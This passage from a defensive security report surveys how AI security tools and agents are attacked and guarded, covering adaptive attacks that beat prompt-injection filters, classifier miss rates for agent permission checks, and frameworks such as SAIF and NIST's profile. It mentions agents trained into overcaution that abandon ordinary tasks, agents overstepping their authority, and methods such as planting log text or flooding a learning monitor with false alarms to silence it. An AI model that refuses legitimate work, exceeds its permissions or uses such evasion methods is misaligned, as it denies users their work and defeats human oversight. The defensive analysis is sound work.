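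When *m* is 10%, both guards miss 10 out of 1,000 attacks if their errors are independent, 55 if the correlation *ρ* is 0.5, and 100 if their errors coincide.

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers allows a similar calculation with a person as the second guard. Auto mode's classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116, but they refused six. The commands that the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to recognise as dangerous too.

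An attacker can make the overlap worse by looking for text that misleads both guards, so a correlation measured on ordinary attacks will make the pair look better than it is. The second guard also adds false alarms, as a second malware detector does.

### Guards that refuse legitimate work

Attackers can also exploit a guard by setting it off. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, gives the example of PromptGuard, a filter that discards an email if it detects an injection. In a SOC, discarding a suspicious log line could destroy evidence, because the request that carried the planted text may also have attacked the server. A safer default is to keep the line, mark it as suspicious and show it to an analyst.

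Attackers could also exploit limits on repeated refusals. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the session if it is running unattended. This limits what a misled agent can try, but an attacker could end an investigation by getting an unattended security agent with the same rule to propose three forbidden actions in a row. The security tool should treat such a stop as an alarm and pass the case to a person.

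Honest mistakes add up as well. If an investigation involves 200 reviewed actions and the guard wrongly blocks 0.4% of them independently, the chance of at least one wrong block is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

Claude Code gives the agent the reason for each refusal and lets it look for a safer method, so a false alarm usually adds one step. If every refusal ended the session, more than half of these investigations would stop early.

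### Why fixed test sets mislead

Many makers test a filter on a fixed list of known attacks. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of the 100 attacks on the list, and its maker publishes an attack success rate of 1%. An attacker who finds the remaining attack can reuse it and will succeed every time until the maker notices. The 1% is a fair prediction only for attackers who pick from the list at random.

Makers may also have trained the filter on the same kinds of attack that the test uses, in which case a good score partly reflects memorization. A test also stops being informative once every model does well on it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

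In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get forbidden content from a model. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, which they adjusted to each defence and ran with plenty of computing power. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

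| Type of defence | Example | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that emphasise the user's task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

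Fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against the two prompting defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

The researchers also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, who beat every defence they faced. In a selected set of cases, the automated attack succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A case counted as broken if a single participant succeeded. One person with a few hours would do worse, but a product with many customers may also face many attackers.

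Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken and deliberately set no limit on effort, so their figures don't predict how often criminals would succeed. The automated attack on the filters could use each filter's confidence score. The Proof Pudding case showed why a well-designed product would withhold that score. Some of the underlying models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old.

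Their findings about filters are likely to last longer. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked real ones. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer of defence, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

### When more training attacks gave less protection

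Developers often use a program to attack their own model, collect the attacks that work, and train the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a larger collection of attacks can protect the model less well than training on a smaller one.

Researchers ran two published attack programs against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three attacks that were not used to train either copy. The most successful attack on each copy hijacked the one trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of the tasks and the one trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

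They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method. The table gives the number of hijacked tasks out of 40 under the most successful attack.

| Model and training method | Trained on the larger collection | Trained on the smaller collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained by reward | 19 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, trained by reward | 11 | 10 |
| Llama-8B, trained on example answers | 8 | 6 |
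| Qwen3-4B, trained on example answers | 5 | 6 |

The larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is big, and chance could explain part of it. Zorz points out that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. The results are evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee more protection, but weaker evidence that it generally does harm.

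He and colleagues attribute the problem to repetition. An attack program that finds a successful trick tends to reuse it in new words, so thousands of attacks may contain only a few ideas. To check this, they sorted the attacks by technique and measured how well each collection explained attacks from another source. For both programs, the measure soon stopped improving as the collection grew.

The PIPETTE system rewards the attack program for techniques it hasn't used before. Agents trained with PIPETTE resisted nearly all fixed attacks, but adaptive attackers who had about 250 attempts per task still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model.

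Training can also make an agent too cautious. Llama-8B completed 40.21% of ordinary tasks before training and 15.46% after training on example answers to the smaller collection. The researchers suggest that such agents learn to give up when data merely looks suspicious. An agent that abandons every difficult investigation would score well on a test that counted only successful attacks. However, Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks after training with PIPETTE than before.

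### Prompt-injection scores for recent models

Makers now publish prompt-injection test results for the models inside these products. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in several 2026 tests. The figures for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are 100% minus the published resistance scores.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
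| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect test | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect test | Average score | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect test | Average per attempt | 0.21% |

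VentureBeat reports the Opus 4.6 results, and Digital Applied (2026) reports the results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The GPT-5.6 figure is from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which stresses that such rates are not the probability of a breach in real use. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the GPT-6 Sol score and also reports 99.99% resistance to direct attacks. The indirect score matters more for a tool that reads logs, because direct attacks come from the user.

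Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic published its report on Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Scores for an older model with a similar name are a poor substitute for scores for the version used in a product. Even models of the same generation can differ widely. If OpenAI used the same test for both, attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra.

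In the Opus 4.6 results, the attacker's chance of success on the screen task rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 78.6% after about eight. Repeated attempts also helped less than independence would predict in Canale's log tests, so a buyer can't calculate the long-run risk from the single-attempt rate and needs the maker to measure it.

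An attack success rate reported with a number of attempts can also be ambiguous. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeed, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios that the attacker broke within 200 attempts, that chance is 0.41%.

### Why rates from different tests can't be compared

Even for a single product, the miss rate depends heavily on the test. Claude Code's auto mode has at least five.

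| Dangerous actions used to test auto mode | Missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 7% |
| Commands shown to the paid testers | 11% |
| Real cases of agents going too far | 17% |
| Actions beyond the agent's authority in an outside stress test | 81% |

The last figure is from besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises a test with 128 invented scenarios and 253 actions. The scenarios varied how many objects a task could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions (81%) that it should have blocked. Some of these never reached the classifier, because Claude Code allows certain kinds of action without review. Among the 160 actions that the classifier does review, the miss rate was still 70.3%. A buyer who saw only the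 5.7% figure would judge the product very differently from one who saw only the 81%.

Tests of competing products should be read with the same caution. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Without Auto-review, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.03%, about five times the 3.77% in OpenAI's own test.

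Auto-review therefore stopped a large share of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test provides little evidence about how well auto mode works as a guard, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even without it. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacks were not adapted to any of the models compared. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as one observation, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

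Rates also depend on whether a test requires the agent to send out a secret or only to attempt it. Few of these tests resemble work in a SOC, where an attacker may only want the tool to dismiss an alert. Canale's test did measure this, and Gemini 4 closed 17% of the cases after one attempt.

### What a buyer should ask for

A buyer should ask for an adaptive test of the product as shipped, with its default permissions, prompts and guards switched on. A score for the underlying model leaves out the rest of the product, and a score for the strictest settings doesn't apply to customers who keep the defaults. The testers should include people as well as programs, and they should know how the defence works. If a maker advertises thousands of test attacks, the buyer should ask how many different techniques those attacks use.

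Tests should also include some attacks the filter's maker has never seen. Anthropic's work with Apollo Research is a good example. Apollo shared one set of successful attacks, Anthropic used them to improve its classifier, and Apollo then tested the new version on a second set it had held back. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The second set was needed to tell whether Anthropic had fixed a general weakness or only the examples it had been given.

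The maker should break down the results by the attacker's goal and the number of attempts. For a triage agent, goals to test include making it dismiss a real attack, isolate a healthy server or leak a customer record. For each goal, the maker could report the number of separate scenarios and the share broken after one, ten and 100 attempts. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of scenarios can be broken, a test needs about 300 independent scenarios with no successful attacks. The maker should also report false alarms and completed legitimate tasks at the same settings, so that it can't improve its security score by making the tool refuse more work.

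The maker should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the guard or the instructions given to either. The contract should require the maker to report these changes and the new results. The figures in Anthropic's comparison with Codex may already be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published them.

Finally, the buyer should check that the maker's disclosure policy covers attacks like Friendly Fire. A suitable policy would accept reports that planted text can change a verdict, hide an alert or get an action approved, even if the software has no conventional bug. It would also require the maker to tell customers which versions are affected and what they can restrict until a fix is ready.

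## Google's Secure AI Framework

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is a free, voluntary guide to securing AI systems. Companies that build or buy AI security tools can draw some of their requirements from it. It also urges organisations to use AI in their own defence. Google says SAIF is meant to help ensure that AI models "are secure by default" when organisations implement them.

### How SAIF developed

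Google published SAIF in June 2023 as six general elements and describes it as a public version of the framework it uses to secure its own AI. It later added a map of 15 risks and a questionnaire, the *Risk Self Assessment*, that suggests which of the risks apply to an organisation.

In July 2024, Google and other companies launched the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that publishes security advice. In September 2025, Google gave CoSAI the data behind Google's risk map (CoSAI, *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2025). CoSAI now develops its own version of the map in public.

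SAIF 2.0 followed in October 2025. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) introduced a risk map for agents, a reward programme for people who report flaws in Google's AI products, and CodeMender, an agent that repairs vulnerable code.

Google still presents SAIF as 15 risks with a separate section on agents, and its changes in 2026 were mainly to its products. In September it introduced Agent Anomaly Detection, which watches agents for suspicious behaviour and misuse of tools (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*). In November it added controls for agents and automated threat responses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*). Google also uses agents to scan every code change that it deploys on its infrastructure (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026, *Using AI agents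 to secure Google infrastructure*).

### What the six elements ask for

Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach* breaks each element down into tasks.

| Element | What an organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Expand strong security foundations | Check which existing controls work for AI, fill the gaps, and keep track of code, training data and suppliers |
| Extend detection and response | Monitor what goes into and comes out of AI systems, and plan for incidents involving them |
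| Automate defences | Use AI to speed up detection and response, but leave important decisions to people |
| Harmonise platform controls | Use the same tools and controls throughout the organisation, and review its use of AI regularly |
| Adapt controls | Attack its own systems to test them, and update models using incidents and feedback |
| Put AI risks in their business context | List its models, decide who is responsible for each, and match safeguards to the possible harm |

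Part of the first element is now outdated. Google compares prompt injection with SQL injection and suggests adapting the same defences, such as cleaning and limiting inputs. David C considers this comparison misleading. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) acknowledge in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that current models don't rigorously separate instructions from untrusted data.

### Securing AI while defending with it

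An AI security tool is an AI system, so an organisation that follows all six elements should secure the defensive tools that the third element recommends. But Google's original guidance contains little about attackers who try to mislead those tools.

Its main example of automated defence is malware analysis. A model reviews a suspicious program's code, and the analyst then asks it to write a YARA rule, a pattern that scanners use to recognise similar files. The program's author controls much of what the model reads and could mislead it with a false product description, as in the ALIBI experiment. The author could also copy part of a common harmless program into the malware. If the model based its rule on that part, scanners would flag the harmless program too, as in Chung and Mok's allergy attack.

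Google wants people to make important decisions, such as what counts as a threat, because AI systems can be biased or make mistakes. Human judgment helps less against deliberate deception, since the person may be relying on a summary that the attacker has influenced.

Google also expects models that detect fraud to raise fewer complex issues than models that assess consumers' credit. Fraud detectors may raise fewer issues under consumer law, but fraudsters have a strong incentive to study and evade them.

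The fifth element creates another opening for attackers. Google advises organisations to update their models using incidents and user feedback, and attackers can influence both. Under the same element, Google tells organisations to keep up with data poisoning attacks, but it doesn't explain how to protect the feedback.

Later guidance addresses the problem more directly. Google's *Risks* notes that an attacker might evade a classifier that serves as an important safeguard. Google's *Focus on Agents* warns that attackers could exploit weaknesses in the safety classifiers that support an agent. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security consulting business Mandiant, adds that a single poisoned data source can let intruders use a trusted agent to explore a network.

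CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) extends the warning to all such tools: "Every AI tool deployed for defense also expands your attack surface." It advises running them in isolation, restricting their access and monitoring them for manipulation. Organisations should start with low-risk uses, such as adding background information to alerts for analysts to check, and only gradually let the tools act alone. This limits what a misled tool can do but doesn't prevent it from being misled.

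CodeMender is a defensive agent that relies on more than a model's judgement. It uses fuzzing, which runs a program on many unusual inputs, and theorem provers, which check properties of code mathematically. Both depend on how the code works, so a comment claiming the code is safe can't change their results. Other agents then review each patch before a person approves it. If those agents run on the same model as CodeMender, they may make the same mistakes. Fuzzing also means running code that strangers may have written, and Kotsovinos and Flynn don't explain how CodeMender isolates it.

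### The risk map

Google's *SAIF risk map components* divides an AI system into four areas:

- **Data** covers the sources, the cleaning process and the final training set.
- **Infrastructure** covers the code, storage and servers used to train and run a model.
- **Model** covers the model and the software that screens its inputs and outputs.
- **Application** covers the finished product and any agents it uses.

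Google's *SAIF Risk Map* shows where each risk enters, where it becomes visible and where an organisation can reduce it. For example, data can be poisoned before a company collects it, and the poisoning can become visible during training or in the model's behaviour. The company can reduce the risk early by cleaning the data and controlling who can change it. Google treats prompt injection and evasion as inherent in AI models, so its controls can reduce those risks but not eliminate them.

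The map also divides responsibility between model creators, who train or develop models, and model consumers, who build products with them. Creators alone are responsible for reducing four of the 15 risks, including data poisoning. Consumers alone are responsible for another five, including "rogue actions", Google's term for unintended actions by an agent. Both groups can reduce the remaining six, which include prompt injection and evasion.

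A company that builds a triage agent on another company's model is clearly a consumer. The web shop that buys the agent fits neither role as well, because it doesn't train the model or build the product but does decide what the agent may do on its network. If the agent's maker retrains on the shop's alerts, the shop's analysts also produce training data. The map makes model creators responsible for data poisoning, even though the shop may be the first to notice strange patterns in its own alerts.

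In its principles for agents, CoSAI (2025) divides responsibility among model producers, agent developers, service implementers and agent users. It advises them to agree on their responsibilities before anyone chooses a model. CoSAI published a fuller framework for shared responsibility in May 2026 (CoSAI, 2026).

### Three principles for agents

Díaz and colleagues base their advice on agents on three principles.

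**Agents need human controllers.** Every agent should have identified users, and the system should distinguish their instructions from all other text. A person should confirm any critical or irreversible action. These rules are harder to apply to a triage agent that starts automatically when an alert arrives, because there may be no user present. Its instructions then come from whoever configured it, and its maker has to decide in advance which actions must wait for a person's approval.

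Díaz and colleagues go further than traditional least privilege by proposing that an agent's permissions change with its task. An agent helping with creative writing, for example, should temporarily lose the ability to delete files. The web shop's triage agent could likewise be allowed to isolate only the machine named in the current alert. An agent should never be able to increase its own permissions, and users should be able to inspect and revoke them.

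**Agents' actions and plans should be observable.** The system should log what the agent reads, which tools it uses and what it produces, including its reasoning where possible. But these logs also contain any text that an attacker planted in the agent's input. CoSAI recommends using AI to monitor other AI systems, and the same text could mislead a monitoring model that reads the full logs. Ordinary code can avoid this by checking only the structured parts of the logs, such as the name of the tool and the machine it affected.

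The maker should also label each action by its effects, such as whether it only reads data or changes something. For a SOC, this label matters most for closing an alert, which looks minor because it changes a single database field but can hide an intrusion.

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) calls its approach "aspirational", so it doesn't necessarily describe how every Google product works today.

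### Combining fixed rules with models

Google puts these principles into practice with two layers of defence. The first is a policy engine, ordinary software that intercepts each action before it runs and allows it, blocks it or asks a person. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, the engine for an agent that makes purchases might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user about those between $100 and $500. The web shop's engine could let the triage agent isolate an office laptop, ask a person before isolating the payment server, and refuse any request to disable every administrator's account.

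In the second layer, developers train the agent's model on examples of attacks and add guard models. Another model can examine the agent's plan and flag it if it looks risky.

Díaz and colleagues argue that agents need both layers. A policy engine is predictable and easy to test, but the people who write its rules can't foresee every situation. If an agent reads a document and then sends an email, it may be sending the summary its user asked for or leaking the document to an attacker. A simple rule can't distinguish these cases, and blocking both would make the agent less useful. A model can take the context into account, but new attacks can still mislead it, so Google doesn't rely on models alone for critical or irreversible actions.

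The evidence supports using fixed rules for the most important limits. Ordinary code blocked every unsafe request in Santos-Grueiro's tests, while adaptive attacks usually beat the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

Some of Google's suggested rules would need changing for a SOC. One rule would stop an agent from sending email outside the company after reading data from a suspicious source, unless the user approves. This suits an office assistant, which rarely reads such data, but a triage agent reads it in almost every investigation and would need approval for nearly every outside email. A list of permitted recipients would be more practical.

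### Five failures and SAIF's controls

The table compares five failures of AI security tools with Google's list of risks and its *Controls*. The last column gives protections that Google doesn't list as controls for the corresponding risk.

| Failure | Closest SAIF risk | Main SAIF controls | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An altered file evades a classifier | Model evasion | Adversarial training and testing | A second kind of detector, and features that are hard to change |
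| Attackers influence the feedback that a detector learns from | Data poisoning | Cleaning training data, controlling access, checking integrity | A limit on data from any one source, and a role for the customer |
| Text in a log misleads a summary | Prompt injection | Screening inputs and outputs, adversarial training and testing | A check against evidence that the attacker can't write |
| An agent runs hostile code | Rogue actions | Limited permissions, user approval, logging | A sandbox as a separate control |
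| Attackers provoke a tool into blocking harmless users | None, though rogue actions is closest | Limited permissions, user approval, logging | Automatic expiry, caps on the number of actions, and protection for critical systems |

Google also lists general controls that apply to every risk, such as simulated attacks, threat detection and incident response. A careful organisation might find the missing protections through these controls, but it wouldn't find them by following the risk map.

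Google defines model evasion as causing mistakes by "slightly perturbing" an input, and its main example is a stop sign with stickers on it. That definition suits images better than malware, whose authors can make much larger changes. The OWASP AI Exchange, a free guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, has a broader set of controls. A matching text hosted by EXIN, a certification body, lists five for evasion, including handling suspicious inputs and using more robust models. For input attacks in general, it also lists hiding the model's confidence, which would have addressed the leaked scores in the Proof Pudding case.

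The controls for prompt injection work best against text that contains instructions. They offer less protection against the cover stories in Canale's log tests, which contained none. The Gemini Cloud Assist flaw was easier to address because Google could make links in the summaries unclickable.

SAIF does not list sandboxing as a separate control, but Díaz and colleagues include it in the infrastructure that agents with limited powers need. An organisation that used only the list of controls could miss it.

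The largest gap in Google's framework is provoked blocking, in which attackers trigger false alarms so that a defensive model cuts off customers or servers. The framework's "denial of ML service" risk covers attacks that make a model unavailable, but here the model stays available. The "rogue actions" risk may not apply either, because a detection classifier can cut off customers or servers without an agent.

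### What Google Cloud turns on by default

*Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, by Curry and Beanish, matches SAIF's controls to Google products. It separates what Google provides automatically from what customers should consider adding. Its table gives examples for companies that build AI products on Vertex AI, Google's development platform.

| Area | Provided automatically | Left to the customer |
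|---|---|---|
| Access to models and data | Encryption | Least-privilege permissions, barriers against data theft |
| Activity logs | Records of administrators' actions | Records of access to data |
| Model inputs | Gemini's training against attacks | Model Armor, which filters prompts, or a guard model |
| Model outputs | Fixed filters for the most harmful content | Model Armor, adjustable filters |
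| Prompts and responses | No use for training Google's models without permission | Logging |

The company building the product should make some of these choices, because Google can't know which permissions a triage agent needs. Others, such as logging, involve a trade-off. Vertex AI doesn't log prompts or responses by default, except to monitor for abuse. This protects privacy, but a company that keeps the default may be unable to find out which log entry misled its agent. A maker of security tools should turn on logging before delivery and protect the stored text.

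Adding Model Armor would not be enough to make a tool secure by default, because Nasr and colleagues defeated it and other filters with adaptive attacks.

### How useful SAIF is

SAIF sets no pass marks, such as a maximum rate for successful attacks or false alarms. Its questionnaire asks whether an organisation tests and trains its models against attacks. A maker could answer yes after trying a fixed list of 100 known attacks or after commissioning a long adaptive test, although the adaptive test is much stronger evidence.

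However, a single limit for every tool would be hard to justify, because far more mistakes are tolerable in a tool that blocks an address for ten minutes than in one that deletes files. Google could instead ask makers to publish the results of adaptive tests, so that buyers could judge whether a tool was good enough for their use.

Google has a commercial interest in SAIF's advice to automate defences, because it sells cloud services, AI security tools and filters such as Model Armor. But SAIF's lists of risks and controls don't depend on Google's products, and anyone can read them for free. They name 24 controls and who can implement each one, which makes them more useful to an engineer than SAIF's six original elements.

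CoSAI makes the work less dependent on Google, but not independent of the industry. Its main sponsors include Google, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, Trend Micro and Zscaler, according to CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025), and a Google employee co-chairs its governing board. In its paper for defenders, CoSAI assesses frameworks from NIST, CISA, MITRE, OWASP, Amazon and MIT, but not SAIF. It considers OWASP's Top 10 list of risks for language models practical but too narrow, because the list leaves out other kinds of AI. Detection classifiers are among those left out, while SAIF's broader map at least includes an entry for evading them.

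CoSAI's principles for agents closely resemble Google's in calling for human accountability, strict limits and transparency, but they are more cautious about human approval. Under one of SAIF's controls, agents ask for a user's approval whenever they change user data or act on the user's behalf, which would send a busy SOC a constant stream of requests. CoSAI warns that relying too much on people causes fatigue and turns safeguards into "security theater". It would have people set the limits in advance and review only risky or unusual actions. Anthropic's study of permission prompts supports CoSAI's approach.

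CoSAI also wants developers to decide in advance how an agent should fail, for example by stopping or by falling back on a few predictable functions. A triage agent that lost contact with its model could keep collecting logs but leave every alert open for an analyst.

CoSAI's work on agent identity covers how to prove which agent is making a request and what that agent is allowed to do. Ian Molloy of IBM points out in *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026) that "credentials can be correct while outcomes are still harmful". For instance, a triage agent that is misled into isolating the wrong server may be using its own valid key.

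Any developer can join CoSAI's technical work for free, and its risk map is in a public repository. Makers of security tools could therefore propose an entry for provoked blocking and list expiry dates and caps on automatic actions as controls.

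## Government guidance, standards and law

Like SAIF, most government publications on AI security are advice, which a maker can ignore. The European Union also has binding laws, but how far they apply to an AI security tool depends on details such as whether it runs on the customer's computers or in the cloud. Few of these texts discuss AI used for defence.

### Advice on building AI

In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines cover AI systems in general, including malware classifiers, but have no section on defensive tools.

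The agencies want makers to build in the safest settings. Where customers need a choice, the default should be broadly secure against common threats. If a model can trigger actions, makers should restrict those actions and, where necessary, add fail-safes outside the model. The agencies give makers this responsibility because customers often can't see or fix weaknesses in a model.

### Advice on using agents

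The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is specifically about AI agents. Six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US wrote it, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies sort the risks into five categories, and the table shows how these apply to the web shop's triage agent.

| Risk | What concerns the agencies | What could happen at the web shop |
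|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | Planted text leads the agent to use an administrator's login |
| Design and configuration | Software checks permissions only at start-up, or barely separates one system from another | The agent keeps using a permission that the shop withdrew hours ago |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to shorten the queue closes real alerts |
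| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | One agent's false summary leads another to isolate a server |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace which component caused an action | The records show only that the agent used its own valid key |

In one of their scenarios, a patching agent has permission to change almost any file. An insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it. They also want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

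The agencies advise that an agent should, by default, stop and call in a person when it is uncertain. That would help with a garbled log or a missing record, but less with the cover stories in Canale's tests, because a model that accepts a story as true is unlikely to flag uncertainty. The agencies also suggest having redundant agents check one another, but these can make the same mistakes, as guard models do. Their advice to confirm critical facts against several sources is more useful, as long as the attacker can't write to all of them.

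The agencies' guidance has no section on AI used for defence. The closest it comes is an example in which a phishing email causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. But its general advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks would affect defenders more than most users. Read strictly, it rules out an agent that can isolate a payment server, and perhaps one that reads customer records.

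They end by advising organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Giving up some efficiency in an office mostly means losing working time, which costs money. In a SOC, it also slows the response and gives an intruder longer to do damage. The preference for reversible actions still holds there, since quarantining a file, for example, takes no longer than deleting it.

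### What NIST says about manipulated defensive tools

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers AI-enabled defence in much more detail. It goes through the 106 outcomes in NIST's general cybersecurity framework, such as keeping an inventory of software, and adds advice on each in three areas: "Secure" (protecting an organisation's own AI), "Defend" (using AI for defence) and "Thwart" (resisting attackers who use AI). It also gives each outcome a priority in each area, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational).

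The uses listed under Defend range from sorting alerts to locking down systems automatically. The guidance recommends "safeguarding AI defense actions against adversarial manipulation, model drift, and hallucination" with human checks and confidence thresholds, which indicate whether an output is reliable enough to act on. A threshold can catch an ordinary mistake when the model's confidence is low, but it does little against evasion.

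Megas and colleagues also tell organisations to account for threats that can "directly target or mislead defensive systems". They mean threats that use AI, such as deepfakes and AI-written phishing, but an attacker could also mislead these systems without AI, by planting a sentence in a log.

Their most specific warning concerns a network monitor that keeps learning from daily activity. If an attacker finds a way to set off its alarm without disrupting the network, and does so repeatedly, the model may learn that this behaviour only causes false alarms and "cease to alert operators" when it happens later.

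Suppose the monitor judges a pattern by the share of past alarms that turned out to be real, and stays silent below 10%. If 10 of 20 alarms were real, its estimate is 50%. The attacker then causes 180 false alarms:

10 ÷ 200 = 5%

The monitor now ignores the pattern, so the attacker can use it in a real attack. Megas and colleagues advise organisations either to prevent systems from learning during use or to validate the data first. Every label here is correct, as in the model skewing that Bursztein described, so validation would have to detect that one pattern had suddenly produced nine times as many alarms as in its whole history.

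They tell organisations to decide who is responsible for AI-driven defence, such as automated blocking, and rate this a top priority. Organisations should also define "conditions for disabling AI autonomy" while responding to a risk. The web shop might suspend automatic isolation whenever the tool isolates more than five machines in an hour.

They recommend that organisations measure a tool's precision, its recall (the share of real attacks it catches) and how often people override it. Recall is the hardest to measure in live use, since a missed attack produces no alert to count. People may also rarely override a tool because they trust it too much.

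Some of the priorities look too low for tools that read hostile input. Testing a supplier's AI with adversarial inputs before adopting it has a priority of 3, as does ranking defensive models by the harm they could cause if compromised. Megas and colleagues stress that a 3 doesn't mean unimportant, but a busy security team will start with the items rated 1.

The profile is also unfinished. NIST released this preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* reports more than 1,400 comments from 144 submissions. Their themes included the special problems of agents and the meaning of "standard cybersecurity practices apply", a phrase that many of the profile's entries use in place of advice. NIST published *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) on 3 August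 2026, and NIST's record of that report still listed the profile as a draft.

NIST is updating its taxonomy of attacks too. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft that focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. The draft uses the term "super intelligence" systems for AI systems, so readers who search for "AI" may overlook it.

### The British code and the European standard

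In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, with 13 principles. ETSI, a European standards body, based its standard EN 304 223 on the code, setting baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Both documents are broad enough to cover defensive AI, though neither has a separate section on it.

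Several of the code's requirements are relevant to AI security tools. Developers and operators must design a system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. They may give it only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and they must assess the risk of those permissions. They must also reassess threats when they add or change a setting. Operators must keep logs and analyse them for signs of problems such as poisoned data.

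The rule on permissions comes closest to a secure default. If a triage agent only recommends verdicts, its maker can't justify giving it permission to close alerts. The rule restricts an agent sold to isolate machines less, because isolation is part of its function. The maker still has to decide which machines the agent may isolate and for how long, and the code leaves that decision to the risk assessment.

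### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes secure by default a legal duty. It applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must supply these products with a secure default configuration, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer on a tailor-made product. Customers must also be able to reset a product to its original state.

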